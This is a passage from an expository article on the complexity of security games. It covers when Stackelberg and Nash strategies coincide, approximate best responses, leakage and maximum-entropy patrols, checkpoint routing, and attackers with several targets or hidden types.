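This is consistent with the theorem, which is about algorithms that solve the game for every choice of payoffs. The game is easy here because equal payoffs make all the lines interchangeable. If the payoffs vary from line to line, the symmetry disappears and the class of games is NP-hard. *Robust randomized matchings* (2017) makes a similar point about a game in which one player picks a matching. That player's best-response problem is NP-hard, but this does not prove that the optimal strategies are hard to find,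 because the payoffs come from the matching problem itself and cannot be varied to build a test like Xu's.

### Nash equilibria

In two-player games written as tables, finding even one Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Security games are easier because their Nash equilibria correspond one to one to those of a zero-sum game, as Korzhyk and colleagues showed in 2011. The zero-sum game keeps the attacker's payoffs and gives the defender the negative of each one.

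The correspondence keeps the defender's strategy and rescales the attacker's. If the attacker hits target i with probability y_i in the original game, the matching probability in the zero-sum game is proportional to

y_i · (r_i − c_i) / (ρ_i − ζ_i).

The defender's best response depends only on the weights. Each weight has the factor r_i − c_i in the original game and ρ_i − ζ_i in the zero-sum game. Rescaling the attacker's strategy cancels this difference, so the weights in the two games are proportional and the same allocations are best for the defender. The attacker's payoffs are the same in both games, and the rescaled strategy puts positive probability on the same targets, so it is still a best response.

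One of their examples has two targets and one guard:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, covered (r) | 1 | 2 |
| Defender, uncovered (c) | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, covered (ζ) | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker, uncovered (ρ) | 2 | 1 |

If the guard always stands at target 1, the attacker gets 1 from either target. If the guard is sometimes elsewhere, target 1 is worth more than 1. The defender's only Nash strategy is therefore to guard target 1 every day. If the attacker hits target 1 two times in three, both targets have a weight of 2/3, so the defender has no reason to move the guard. In the zero-sum game, the attacker's corresponding strategy is to hit each target half the time, which again gives equal weights.

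A defender's strategy is therefore part of a Nash equilibrium exactly when it makes the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. For any E, finding such a strategy does not require the defender's payoffs, just as ORIGAMI did not need them when the guards were identical. An algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium by solving one zero-sum game and undoing the rescaling.

Nash equilibria in security games are also interchangeable. If the defender takes a strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker takes one from another, the result is again an equilibrium. A defender who cannot commit therefore does not need to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind. The attacker gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but the defender's payoff may differ between them. In the example, the attacker may hit target 1 with any probability from 2/3 to 1, and the defender's payoff equals that probability.

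An agency may want to know the best and worst of these payoffs. Xu proves that the defender's best and worst equilibria in security games over E can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the best-response problem can be solved in polynomial time.

The obstacle in the proof is that the defender's payoff is a maximum over all allocations, and maximising a function of that kind is usually hard. Interchangeability removes it. Let x be the defender's strategy in some equilibrium that the algorithm has already found. Every equilibrium strategy y of the attacker also forms an equilibrium with x, so the defender's payoff is

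Σ y_i · [x_i · r_i + (1 − x_i) · c_i].

With x fixed, this is a weighted sum of the attack probabilities. A strategy y is an equilibrium strategy for the attacker exactly when y is a best response to x and x is a best response to y. The first condition takes n inequalities. The second takes one inequality for each allocation, but one call to the best-response algorithm checks them all. The ellipsoid method can therefore find both the largest and the smallest payoff. In the example, the two programs maximise and minimise y_1 subject to y_1 ≥ 2y_2 and y_1 + y_2 = 1, which gives 1 and 2/3.

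### When a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy

An agency often does not know whether attackers watch its patrols, so it cannot be sure whether it is playing a Stackelberg or a Nash game. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if guards may skip any part of their schedules, every strong Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy, so the agency can use a strong Stackelberg strategy in either game.

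Suppose the attacker's best payoff is 5 under some commitment, but the defender could have held it to 3. The defender can start from the strategy that holds it to 3 and reduce coverage of the targets that tied at 5 until each is worth 3.01 to the attacker. The attacker still chooses among the same targets, but each is worth less to the attacker than under the original commitment, so each has more coverage. The defender prefers this, so the original commitment was not optimal. An optimal commitment must therefore hold the attacker to the lowest possible payoff, which makes it a Nash strategy.

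The argument fails if guards cannot skip targets. In the paper's counterexample, one guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, covered (r) | 10 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Defender, uncovered (c) | 9 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, covered (ζ) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, uncovered (ρ) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker never prefers targets 3 or 4. If the guard covers the first pair with probability q, target 1 is worth 5 − 3q to the attacker and target 2 is worth 4 − q. The defender much prefers an attack on target 1, so the best commitment is q = 0.5, where the two targets tie at 3.5 and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker cannot observe the commitment, the defender's only Nash equilibrium strategy is q = 1. The attacker then hits target 2, and the defender gets −2. Changing the payoffs can make this gap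 arbitrarily large.

If the guard could skip target 1, the defender could always cover target 2 and cover target 1 two days in three. Each target would then be worth 3 to the attacker, the defender would get about 9.67, and the strategy would also be a Nash strategy. Air marshals do not have this option. Korzhyk and colleagues consider whether a marshal could fly one leg as a civilian, but the marshal would have to promise not to intervene in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe that promise.

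To see how often the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies differ, the researchers generated 1,000 random games with 10 targets for each setting. They computed a Stackelberg strategy for each game, then used a linear program to look for an attacker's strategy that would form a Nash equilibrium with it. When each guard had to cover two or three targets without skipping any, the search generally failed in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and the share fell to zero as the number of schedules grew. This is encouraging for air marshals, who have many possible tours, although real payoffs and schedules are not random.

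When the guards are identical and each can protect any one target, the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies are usually unique and identical. This can fail only if hitting some target when it is covered gives the attacker exactly the equilibrium payoff. If hitting an uncovered target never gives exactly that payoff either, the attacker's Nash strategy is also unique. The attacker then hits the targets that have some coverage with probabilities proportional to 1/(r_i − c_i). In the zero-sum game with losses of 12, 6, 4 and 3, these are the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 found earlier.

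### A condition that the Stackelberg theorem needs

Xu also states the equivalence for strong Stackelberg equilibria. One direction follows from the zero-sum theorem, because zero-sum games are a special case. For the other, he says that a best-response algorithm can check the constraints in the dual of each target's linear program. For attacked target t, the weights in that dual are

w_i = m_i · (ρ_i − ζ_i) for every target i other than t
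w_t = (r_t − c_t) − M · (ρ_t − ζ_t).

Here m_i ≥ 0 is the dual variable for the constraint that target i must not be worth more to the attacker than t, and M is the sum of the m_i. When M is large enough, w_t is negative, which Xu's best-response problem does not allow.

A construction small enough to check by hand shows that the theorem fails for some E unless P equals NP. It starts from an instance of exact 3-cover, with 3m elements and a list of triples. Each element is a target, and there is one extra target, t. E contains the union of any m triples from the list, as well as the set of all targets. The guards must cover every target in the set they choose.

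| | r | c | ζ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each element | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Target t | 11 | 10 | −1 | 0 |

The best-response problem is trivial. The large set contains every other allocation, so it is always a heaviest one when no weight is negative.

Finding the defender's best commitment is not trivial. An element with coverage x_i is worth 1 − x_i to the attacker, which is at least 0, and t is worth −x_t, which is at most 0. The attacker is therefore willing to hit t only if t has no coverage and every element has coverage 1. In that case the defender never uses the large set, and every allocation in the lottery is a union of m triples that covers all 3m elements, so its triples form an exact cover.

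If an exact cover exists, the defender can commit to it and get 10. If none exists, the attacker always hits an element, and the defender's best option is to use the large set and get 0. An algorithm that computed the Stackelberg payoff would therefore solve exact 3-cover, which is NP-hard. With the triples {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6} from the air marshal section, the payoff is 0. Adding {4, 5, 6} to the list raises the payoff to 10.

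The result does not depend on how the attacker breaks ties. Suppose an uncovered t is worth 1/(6m) to the attacker instead of 0. If the defender commits to an exact cover, the attacker strictly prefers t. If no exact cover exists, every union of triples leaves at least one element uncovered. So when the defender uses the large set with probability q < 1, some element is worth at least (1 − q)/(3m), which is more than t can be worth. When q = 1, the elements are worth 0 and t is worth −1.

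The payoffs are less odd than they look. Subtracting 11 from every defender payoff changes no one's choices, and the defender then loses at most 1 if t is attacked and 11 or 12 if any element is attacked. The elements could be busy piers, t an empty warehouse, and the large set a full closure of the harbour. The defender wants the attacker to choose the warehouse, but a closure protects the warehouse too.

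A best-response algorithm that accepted negative weights would also solve exact 3-cover here. If every element has weight 1 and t has weight −1, the large set weighs 3m − 1, and a union of m triples weighs 3m only if it is an exact cover.

Xu's Stackelberg theorem is correct if guards may leave any target uncovered, because an algorithm can then treat the negative weight as zero and drop t afterwards. In the construction, the defender could then use the large set without t and always get 10. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg use the same trick for auctions in *Reducing Revenue to Welfare Maximization* (2013) and note that it may fail when a subset of a feasible allocation is not itself feasible. *Non-additive Security Games* and a follow-up, *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017), avoid the issue by defining the defender's problem for both positive and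 negative weights.

The construction also reverses the order of difficulty found in games written as tables. Here the Nash equilibrium is easy to find, because the defender can use the large set every day, but finding the best commitment is NP-hard.

The same reversal may occur when there are several types of attacker. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, considers identical guards who can each protect any one target, and an attacker whose payoffs depend on a type that only the attacker knows. The defender can still find a best response by sorting, but finding the best commitment is NP-hard. Conitzer and three colleagues have an algorithm for Nash equilibria that seems fast, but they have been unable to prove that it always runs in polynomial time, a question he first posed in 2015. He also cites a 2026 note by OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra, which shows that the equilibria of these games are interchangeable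 except in special cases. Xu's equivalence does not extend to these games because it assumes a single known attacker.

### Approximate best responses

When the best-response problem is NP-hard, an agency may have to settle for an algorithm that finds, say, 63 per cent of the largest possible weight. **Multiplicative weights** can turn such an algorithm into a strategy for the whole game. It starts with equal attack probabilities and uses the algorithm to find an allocation against them. It then raises the attack probability on targets where that allocation does badly for the defender, lowers it on the others, and repeats. The defender's final strategy is to pick one of the rounds at random and use its allocation.

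If every round's allocation has at least a fraction α of the largest possible weight, the final strategy does nearly as well as an optimal strategy would if each guard stopped an attack only with probability α. When the defender's payoff is 0 at every uncovered target, the defender gets nearly α times the value of the game.

When the payoffs are losses, the guarantee is weaker. In the game with losses of 12, 6, 4 and 3, the best expected loss is 2.4. If guards stopped only 63 per cent of attacks, the expected loss at target 1 would be about 4.4 even with a guard there every day, so with α = 0.63 the method guarantees only that the loss is at most about 4.4. Adding 12 to every payoff leaves the game unchanged, but the optimum becomes 9.6 and the guarantee 7.6, which is 79 per cent of the optimum, so a percentage of the optimal payoff means little unless it is clear what counts as zero.

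Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky (2017), in *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games*, measure the approximation by the loss itself. If an algorithm always finds a response whose loss is within a given factor of the smallest possible, the defender can find a strategy whose loss is within the same factor of the best. In one of their games, one player hides an object in one of n boxes and the other chooses the order in which to open them. Ten boxes allow 3.6 million orders, but sorting the boxes by the probability that each holds the object, divided by the cost of opening it, gives the best one. This standard is too strict for tours of three flights, because the smallest possible loss is zero whenever an exact cover exists, so an algorithm within any constant factor of it would have to find the cover.

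Some NP-hard best-response problems can be approximated very closely. If the defender buys cameras at different prices on a fixed budget, choosing the best set for given weights is the knapsack problem, so solving the game exactly is NP-hard by Xu's theorem. Kawase and Sumita (2018), in *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization*, show that when an uncovered target gives a payoff of 0, an algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the optimum in time polynomial in n and in the inverse of that percentage. An agency that can accept a shortfall of 1 per cent can therefore solve quite large games.

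The ellipsoid method can also use approximate best responses. An approximate algorithm may accept a point that violates a constraint, and the points it accepts may not form a convex region, which the method normally requires. Cai and colleagues prove for auctions that the method still gives an approximate solution, and that the allocations it finds along the way are enough to build the lottery.

In 2016, Xu left open the opposite question of whether a good approximation for the game yields one for the best-response problem. In *Packing Steiner trees*, Jain, Mahdian and Salavatipour proved both directions for a related problem in communication networks. A Steiner tree is a set of links that connects a given group of users. They showed that an algorithm can find the minimum-weight tree to within a factor α if and only if an algorithm can, to within the same factor, pack the most traffic into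 trees without exceeding any link's capacity.

Their proof has a close parallel in the test game. If every entry of x is positive, the value of that game is the largest factor by which x can be multiplied while remaining possible. An approximate solver would therefore accept every vector in the relaxed polytope and reject every vector that is still impossible after shrinking by α. The same argument probably works for games in which uncovered targets have payoff 0 and guards may skip targets. With losses, the dependence on the zero point makes the right statement unclear.

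## Attackers who break the model's assumptions

An algorithm's running time can be measured in the number of targets only because the model limits the attacker, who chooses one of n targets and knows the coverage probabilities but nothing about the day's allocation. Real attackers may watch a guard post before striking, choose a route through a city, attack several places at once, or have aims that the defender can only guess. In each case, the number of targets is no longer a good measure of the game's size.

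### An attacker who watches one target

Two lotteries with the same coverage are equivalent when the attacker can't see the draw, but they can differ greatly when the attacker can check one target before attacking another. In the zero-sum game with losses of 12, 6, 4 and 3 and two guards, the best coverage is (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and the expected loss is 2.4. Suppose the attacker sees whether one particular target has a guard, then attacks one of the other three. The table gives the expected loss under four lotteries with this coverage.

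| Lottery | Watches target 1 | Watches target 2 | Watches target 3 | Watches target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals on a line (3 pairs) | 3.20 | 3.60 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Column generation (4 pairs) | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Maximum entropy (6 pairs) | 2.56 | 2.79 | 3.06 | 2.73 |
| Built for a leak at target 1 (6 pairs) | 2.40 | 2.84 | 3.20 | 3.11 |

The interval lottery uses only the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Target 1 is therefore open whenever target 4 is guarded, which happens one day in five, and the attacker then gains 12. On the other days, target 2 is open half the time, so attacking it gains 3 on average. The expected loss is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, twice the intended value.

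Xu, Dughmi and colleagues describe the same problem in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2018), using an example with two rangers, four areas and three times of day. Their lottery mixes three patrol plans, and a poacher who looks at one area in the morning always learns of an area that will be empty in the afternoon. They also prove that some leakage is unavoidable, because when every guard is in use, a guard seen at one place cannot be at any of the others.

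Standard algorithms make the problem worse because they produce short lotteries. A list of at most n allocations is convenient to write down, but an attacker can easily figure it out. In test games with 100 flights, column generation used 53 allocations on average.

#### The most random lottery

Xu and colleagues propose computing the coverage as usual and then choosing, among all lotteries that produce it, the one with the highest entropy. Entropy, −Σ p_e · log p_e, measures how unpredictable a draw is. In the example, this lottery gives {1, 2} a probability of 0.43, {1, 3} 0.25, {1, 4} and {2, 3} 0.12 each, {2, 4} 0.05 and {3, 4} 0.03.

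The maximum-entropy lottery may use every allocation in E, but it can be described with one weight per target. The probability of an allocation is proportional to the product of the weights of the targets it covers. The weights here are about 8.1, 3.7, 2.2 and 1. The product for the pair {1, 2} is about 30, and the products for all six pairs add up to about 70, so the lottery chooses {1, 2} with probability of about 30/70, or 0.43.

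To find the weights and draw from the lottery, the defender has to add up such products over all of E. Xu and colleagues call this generalized counting, because when all weights equal 1 the sum is the number of allocations. They adapt an earlier theorem to show that the defender can draw from the maximum-entropy lottery in polynomial time if and only if it can compute these sums in polynomial time. The best-response problem plays the same role in the ordinary game.

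Counting is easy when guards can stand anywhere. Let a_i be the weight of target i, and let f(i, j) be the sum, over all choices of j targets among the first i, of the product of their weights. Then f(i, j) = f(i − 1, j) + a_i · f(i − 1, j − 1), and a table of n × k entries gives the answer.

Counting is much harder when guards move. Xu and colleagues prove that the maximum-entropy problem is #P-hard for patrols on a grid with only two time points, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. In their proof, k patrols cover all k morning places, and the defender has to count the sets of k afternoon places that the patrols can reach together. A minimum-cost flow algorithm quickly finds the set with the greatest total weight, but no known method counts the sets quickly.

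Two useful cases can still be solved in polynomial time. With a fixed number of patrols, a table can store the sum for every combination of places at each time point, though k patrols and n places require about n^k entries per time point. For air marshals on international round trips, Xu and colleagues sort the flights by time and show that every set of covered flights comes from exactly one pairing of outbound and return flights in which no two pairs cross. These pairings are easy to count. For other games they offer CARD, a heuristic that repeatedly picks a random corner of the coverage polytope and writes the coverage vector as a weighted average of that corner and a point on the far side.

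#### Why not solve for the leak itself

The lottery in the last row of the table is designed for a known leak. If the attacker watches target 1, the leak does not hurt the defender, because every other target is equally attractive after either observation. But the lottery does worse than maximum entropy if the attacker watches any other target.

Such lotteries are also hard to compute. *Security Games with Information Leakage* proved in 2015 that finding the best one is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games where guards can stand anywhere and only one target leaks. In tests by Xu and colleagues, its exact algorithm could handle 25 to 30 targets, whereas the maximum-entropy method and CARD solved games with 300 targets within two minutes. A full model of what the attacker knows at each moment grows even faster. With nine areas, nine time points and two patrols, it can contain 9¹⁸ × 2⁹, or about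 8 × 10¹⁹, distinct states of knowledge.

The remedy worked well in simulated patrols. With nine areas, nine time points and two patrols, the attacker gained little from the leak even after seeing six of the nine areas at the start, because a patrol's first position becomes less useful for predicting its later positions as time passes. All these games were zero-sum with random payoffs. In general-sum games a leak can also help the defender, for instance by steering the attacker to a less important target.

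When one target leaks, meaning the attacker can see whether it is guarded before choosing where to attack, the payoffs depend on the probability that each pair of targets is guarded on the same day. About n²/2 pairwise probabilities therefore replace the n coverage probabilities. Each further target the attacker can watch adds combinations, so the size of the game depends on the number of leaking targets as well as on n.

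### An attacker who chooses a route

After the 2008 attacks, the Mumbai police began setting up checkpoints on the city's roads. In a game that models these checkpoints, the attacker starts at one of several landing places and drives to a target, and the attack fails if any road on the route has a checkpoint. Each of the defender's allocations is a set of k roads to put checkpoints on. In a network of 20 junctions where a road joins every pair, five checkpoints allow about 2 billion allocations, and the attacker has about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ routes between two given junctions that pass no junction twice.

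When an attacker travels through a network, the coverage probabilities of individual roads no longer determine the payoffs. Suppose a route uses two roads, each with a checkpoint half the time. If the checkpoints always appear on different days, they stop every attack on this route, but if they always appear on the same days, they stop only half. In 2016, Iwashita, Ohori and colleagues noted in *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games with Cut-Based Graph Contraction* that nobody had found a counterpart of the coverage vector for these games.

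The game is easy to solve if there is only one target, or if all targets have the same value. A **minimum cut** is the smallest set of roads whose closure would separate the attacker from every target. If it has five roads and the defender places two checkpoints on them uniformly at random, every route meets a checkpoint with probability at least 2/5. The attacker can choose uniformly at random among five routes that share no road, and two checkpoints block at most two of them, so neither side can improve on 2/5. This argument fails when targets have different values, because a cut that protects one target may do little for another.

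#### The double oracle method

Column generation adds the defender's allocations one at a time but keeps all n targets in the program. The **double oracle method** adds strategies for both sides. It starts with a few defender allocations and a few attacker routes, solves that small game, and finds each side's best response in the full network to the other's current strategy. It adds these responses to the small game and repeats until neither side can do better with a strategy outside it.

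In a small example network, road A leads from the start to a junction. From there, road B leads to a bank, where an attack causes a loss of 8, and road C leads to a station, where the loss is 4. Road D runs directly from the start to the station. The defender has one checkpoint.

| Round | Checkpoint positions in the game | Routes in the game | Expected loss | Defender adds | Attacker adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
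| 1 | A | A–B | 0 | nothing | D |
| 2 | A | A–B and D | 4 | D | nothing |
| 3 | A and D | A–B and D | 2.67 | nothing | nothing |

In the final strategy, the defender puts the checkpoint on A two days in three and on D otherwise. This is optimal for the whole network, even though the method never listed roads B and C as checkpoint positions or included the route A–C.

Both best-response problems are NP-hard. The defender has to choose k roads that intercept as much value as possible from the attacker's mixture of routes, and the attacker has to find a route that avoids the most likely combinations of checkpoints. The older solver RUGGED solves both problems exactly in every round. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe present SNARES in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*. It tries a fast heuristic for each side first and calls the exact algorithm only if the heuristic finds no improvement. The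 defender's heuristic repeatedly adds the road that intercepts the most remaining value, which achieves at least 63 per cent of the largest possible gain over having no checkpoints. SNARES also starts from allocations on the minimum cut around the most valuable target. In tests on random networks with 50 junctions, it needed the exact algorithm in 1.69 per cent of rounds for the defender and 15.81 per cent for the attacker.

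On a part of southern Mumbai with 252 junctions and four checkpoints, RUGGED took nine and a half hours and SNARES took 31 seconds. SNARES also solved the road network of the whole city, with 9,503 junctions and 20,416 roads:

| Checkpoints | Time with 4 targets | Time with 8 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 s | 27 s |
| 5 | 1,209 s | 7,289 s |
| 10 | 27 s | 130 s |
| 15 | 13 s | 101 s |

With eight targets, the game with five checkpoints took 56 times as long to solve as the game with ten, even though five checkpoints allow only about 3 × 10¹⁹ allocations and ten allow about 3.5 × 10³⁶. In games with air marshals, the difficulty of solving also rises and then falls as the number of marshals grows.

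These averages do not reliably predict running times in a new city. Iwashita and colleagues found that moving the starting points and targets changed running times greatly, and that solvers could need days. Their method shrinks the network by letting the defender choose a set of candidate roads and merging the junctions at the ends of every other road. A solution for the smaller network guarantees the same protection in the real one, but it is optimal only if the candidates include the roads an optimal strategy uses.

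The size of a route game is measured by the size of the map and the number of checkpoints. Even by this measure, the running time is not guaranteed to be polynomial. In practice, it depends on how many allocations and routes the double oracle method has to generate.

#### Attackers who change their route on the way

A hacker can change routes partway through an attack. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) studies a computer network in which each link has a control, such as a password or a firewall. An attempt on a control takes time and may fail. After a set number of failures the control locks, and the attacker can switch to any other exposed control at any moment. A success after time T is worth e^(−λT), so its value falls with delay at rate λ. The defender has a fixed amount of delay to spread over the controls. The defender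 therefore no longer chooses from an exponential list of allocations, but the attacker now needs a plan for every possible history of failures. Ten exposed controls with 100 permitted attempts each have about 10²⁰ combinations of failure counts.

The paper proves that always trying the exposed control with the highest index is optimal for the attacker if the network is **series-parallel**, meaning that it can be built up by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. A control's index is the smallest cash offer for which the attacker would abandon that line of attack, and it depends on the control's own failures and on what lies behind it.

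For a last control before the target, it follows from one equation. Let p be the chance that the next attempt succeeds and β the factor by which its delay shrinks the payoff. An attacker who would take the offer γ after a failure is indifferent when

γ = β · p + β · (1 − p) · γ,

which gives γ = βp / (1 − β(1 − p)).

One of the paper's examples shows why the rest of the network matters. With λ = 1, an attack on control A always succeeds but takes 2.5 units of time, so A's index is e^(−2.5), or 0.08. An attack on control B always succeeds in 1 unit and exposes 20 further controls, each of which takes 0.1 units and allows one attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success. B's index is about 0.18, so the attacker starts with B and has an expected reward of 0.177. An attacker who treated the 20 continuations as separate routes, each with its own copy of B, would choose A and get 0.082.

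Tan and colleagues compute all the indices in time proportional to Q · d, where Q is the total number of permitted attempts across all controls and d is the number of levels of joining needed to build the network. Q is essentially the length of the input, which lists a success probability for every attempt. On their test networks the method took under 15 seconds, while a standard solver that tracks every state failed to finish any of them in 15 minutes. Finding the defender's best allocation took longer, about 20 to 30 minutes on one processor core for two published attack models with 11 and 12 controls and Q = 10,000. The speed depends on assuming that one successful branch is enough. If some steps require the attacker to complete several branches, the attacker's problem becomes NP-hard.

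### An attacker who hits several targets

The attacks of 11 September 2001 and those in Mumbai struck several places at once. *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) models an attacker who hits a fixed number of different targets, with the payoffs added together. The guards are identical, and each can protect any target.

With a single attack, the defender's Nash strategy does not depend on the defender's own payoffs, but this is no longer true with several attacks. If there are two targets, two attacks and one guard, the attacker hits both targets regardless. The defender should therefore put the guard where it reduces the defender's loss the most, even if guarding the other target would hurt the attacker more.

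Korzhyk works through a game with four targets, three guards and two attacks. The last two rows of the table give its equilibrium.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, uncovered | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Attacker, covered | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender's gain from a guard | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Coverage | 0.81 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Chance of an attack | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

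Target 2 is always guarded, but the attacker always hits it because it is still worth 1 to the attacker, while the other three targets are worth 0.97 each. The second attack hits one of those three at random, with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. A guard gains the defender 1, 3 or 0.5, respectively, if its target is attacked. The average gain is therefore 0.3 at each of the three, so the defender has no reason to move a guard.

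The algorithm begins with no guards, so the attacker hits targets 1 and 2. It then adds coverage in small amounts while keeping both sides in equilibrium. The first coverage goes to target 2, where a guard helps the defender most. Coverage there stops at 1/3, because target 2 is then worth 3 to the attacker, the same as target 3, and some of the attack has to shift before the defender can add more. There are at most 6n such phases, and each takes time proportional to n, so the total time grows with n². With up to 300 targets and 70 guards and attacks, Korzhyk's program finished in under a second. The equilibria are also interchangeable, as in the game with one attack.

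Finding the best commitment is NP-hard, even with one guard. The proof starts from the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Item i has weight w_i and value v_i, and the limit is 1. Attacking target i gives the attacker w_i if it is unguarded and w_i − 1 if it is guarded, and the defender loses v_i either way. The attacker has as many attacks as there are items, and the game includes the same number of dummy targets, which are worth nothing to either player.

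If the guard covers target i with probability w_i, the attacker's expected payoff there is exactly 0, and the attacker switches to a dummy target. Deterring an attack on target i therefore takes a fraction w_i of the guard's time, and these fractions can sum to at most 1. Suppose three targets have weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and values of 10, 9 and 6. The guard can deter attacks on the first and third and save 16, but cannot deter attacks on the first two and save 19, because the fractions would sum to 1.1.

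This is a weak form of hardness, because knapsack problems are difficult only when the numbers have many digits. Korzhyk reports an algorithm for games in which, as in this proof, a guard does not change the defender's payoff at the attacked target. Its running time is polynomial in n and in the magnitude of the payoffs, but not in their number of digits. The size of the game therefore depends partly on how precisely the modeller states the payoffs.

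#### Damage that does not add up

A joint attack can do much more damage than the sum of the separate payoffs. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* gives an example of a network with 20 nodes, two of which together form a bridge. Removing either node causes a loss of 39, but removing both splits the network and causes a loss of 238 instead of 78. The defender should protect this pair with probability 0.63, whereas a model that adds the separate losses gives a probability of 0.34.

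When an attacker can hit several targets, the modeller has to count groups of targets. With 100 targets and up to three attacks, there are 166,750 groups, and for n targets and up to c attacks the number grows roughly as n^c. The paper treats c as fixed in its main model. It proves that solving the zero-sum game is then equivalent to solving a single optimisation problem over E, whose objective can reward combinations of targets as well as single ones.

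#### Drones over a city

*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) combines several attacks with movement. Each attacking drone carries a limited number of charges and enough battery for a limited number of steps, and it strikes places along its path until a defending drone meets it. The defender learns where a drone is after its first strike and can redirect the defending drones, which the attacker cannot see. A drone with three charges and five possible moves at each of 19 steps has about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ plans from a given starting place, and three such drones together have about 1.7 × 10⁴⁹.

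Their method, S2D2, divides the city into neighbourhoods, solves a game between one defending drone and one attacking drone in each, and then distributes the defending drones over the neighbourhoods. In tests on maps of 80 cities with up to 277,000 places, it protected the cities better than greedy rules based on earlier work. The researchers' proof that S2D2 comes close to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium covers only maps that meet certain conditions. For other maps, the tests show that it beats the greedy rules but not how far it falls short of the optimum. The size of this game depends more on the number of drones and their battery life than on the number of targets.

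### An attacker with a hidden type

The Los Angeles police used a model in which each possible type of attacker has its own payoffs and a probability. The guards are still identical, each type attacks one target, and the n coverage probabilities still describe the defender's strategy completely. The difficulty comes from the attacker's plans, which name a target for each type.

With n targets and m types there are nᵐ plans, so solving a linear program for each takes time polynomial in n only if m is fixed. With 20 targets and 10 types, there are about 10¹³ programs to solve.

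Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016), in *Catcher-Evader Games*, prove that no polynomial-time method for any number of types exists unless P equals NP. Their proof turns a logical formula into a security game. Each variable p has two targets, "p" and "not p", and there is one guard per variable. Two more targets serve as a prize worth 1 to the defender and a disaster with an enormous loss. The types are equally likely and come in three kinds:

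- For each of the variables' targets, one type attacks it unless it always has a guard, and otherwise goes for the prize.
- For each variable, one type causes the disaster if both of its targets ever have a guard.
- For each clause, one type causes the disaster if all the targets named in the clause ever have a guard.

To send enough types to the prize, the defender must always guard exactly one target of each pair, and the guarded targets stand for the false statements. The formula "(p or q) and (not p or q)" gives six targets, two guards and eight types. If the guards always stand at "p" and "not q", two of the eight types go for the prize and none causes the disaster, so the defender gets 0.25. These positions stand for p being false and q true, which satisfies the formula. If no assignment satisfies a formula, the defender gets less than she would if one did.

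Unlike the knapsack proof, this one does not rely on numbers with many digits, so rounding the payoffs would not make the problem easy.

Finding a Nash equilibrium looks much easier, but nobody has proved that it is. The algorithm of Li and colleagues again starts with no guards and adds coverage while preserving the equilibrium. The types complicate this because one type may have to give up a target so that another can take it over. The algorithm uses minimum-cost flows to arrange these exchanges. It provably finds an equilibrium, and each round takes polynomial time, but the proven limit on the number of rounds is exponential in the product of the numbers of targets and types. For 10 targets and 10 types, the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹. In tests with random payoffs and equal numbers of targets and types, the number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of targets.

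Li and colleagues know of no games that need more than polynomially many rounds. They show that a fast algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium would also solve a minimum-cost matching problem, which explains why the flows are hard to avoid. This doesn't rule out a polynomial bound, because matching can be solved in polynomial time.

Conitzer still listed the question as open in 2026. Li and colleagues stated in their 2016 paper that the equilibria are always interchangeable, but Conitzer says only that this appears to hold in generic games, meaning those without coincidental relations between the payoffs.
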